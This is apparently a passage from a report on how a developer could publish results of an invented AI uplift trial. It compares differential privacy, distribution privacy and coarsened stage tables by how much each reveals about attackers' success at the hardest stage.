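When ε is small, the two probabilities must be nearly equal, so the output can depend very little on any one person. The ε values of successive releases add up. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft that the US standards agency NIST finalized in 2025, gives an example in which ten analyses with an ε of 0.1 each use up a total privacy budget of 1.

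Differential privacy protects the individual volunteers, but the danger from a stage table comes from the average. Dwork gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. The finding harms her whether or not she took part, and differential privacy doesn't prevent that, because learning such things is the purpose of research. Similarly, an attacker benefits from learning that most people fail at stage C, whichever volunteers' results showed it.

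Noise that protects individuals does little to hide a stage's pass rate. With ε at 1, a common way of protecting a count changes it by about one person on average. In the invented trial, 800 of the 4,000 people who reach C pass it, so a change of one person would move the rate by 0.025 percentage points. In a small trial where four out of 20 pass, it would move the rate by five points, but chance alone makes that rate uncertain by much more. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) describes the same weakness when noise is added to every record separately. The noise hides individuals but averages out over many of them, so an attacker can still estimate the mean.

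Differential privacy could still help protect participants from being identified. A table that divides a small trial by education and prior experience may have only one person in some cells, and colleagues might recognize that person. sdcTools' *Frequency tables* warns that a reader can also isolate someone by subtraction. A developer that publishes completion by group should use differential privacy to protect its volunteers, but this doesn't affect whether the stage rates are safe to publish.

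Some methods are designed to hide averages. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) gives the example of a government that wants to release a summary of its census data without revealing the proportion of people on low incomes. The method makes the output look much the same whatever that proportion is. Lin and colleagues point out that this can require a lot of noise, because datasets with different averages may also differ in many other ways.

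Even a perfect method of this kind would work only when the figure the reader wants does not reveal the figure to be hidden. A developer could use one to release data on how participants used the AI system while hiding the success rate at C. But telling an analyst how often attackers with a way past C would succeed would reveal that rate, because the analyst could calculate it from the answer and the public total.

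### What each method answers and reveals

The next table assumes that the overall success rates are public. The figures for attackers with a way past C are for novices, and the true values are 20% without AI and 43.2% with it.

| Method | Can an analyst reweight by covariate group? | Success for someone with a way past C | What readers learn about the stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals only | No | 4–100%; 8.64–100% | Almost nothing |
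| Completion by broad group | Yes | 4–100%; 8.64–100% | Almost nothing |
| A merged with B, and C with D | Only if given for each group | 4–40%; 8.64–72% | The second half is harder, and AI helps more in the first |
| Ranges of 25 points | Roughly, if given for each group | 19–56%; 35–75% | C is the hardest stage |
| Exact rates for unnamed stages | Only if given for each group | One of 5%, 8% or 20%; one of 9.6%, 10.8%, 14.4% or 43.2% | One stage has a rate of 20%, but not which |
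| Stage ratios without rates | No | 4–46%; 8.64–100%; the uplift ratio is exact | Where AI helps, but not which stage is hardest |
| Typical-stage effect | No | No success rates; the uplift ratio is wrong | Nothing about any one stage |
| Developer reweights by group on request | Yes | Not answered | Almost nothing |
| Developer answers a question about C | Not needed | Exact | The rate at C |
| Developer answers one question covering all four stages | Yes, if the question specifies the groups | Not answered separately | How hard the hardest stage is, but not which it is |
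| Full stage table for each group | Yes | Exact | Everything |
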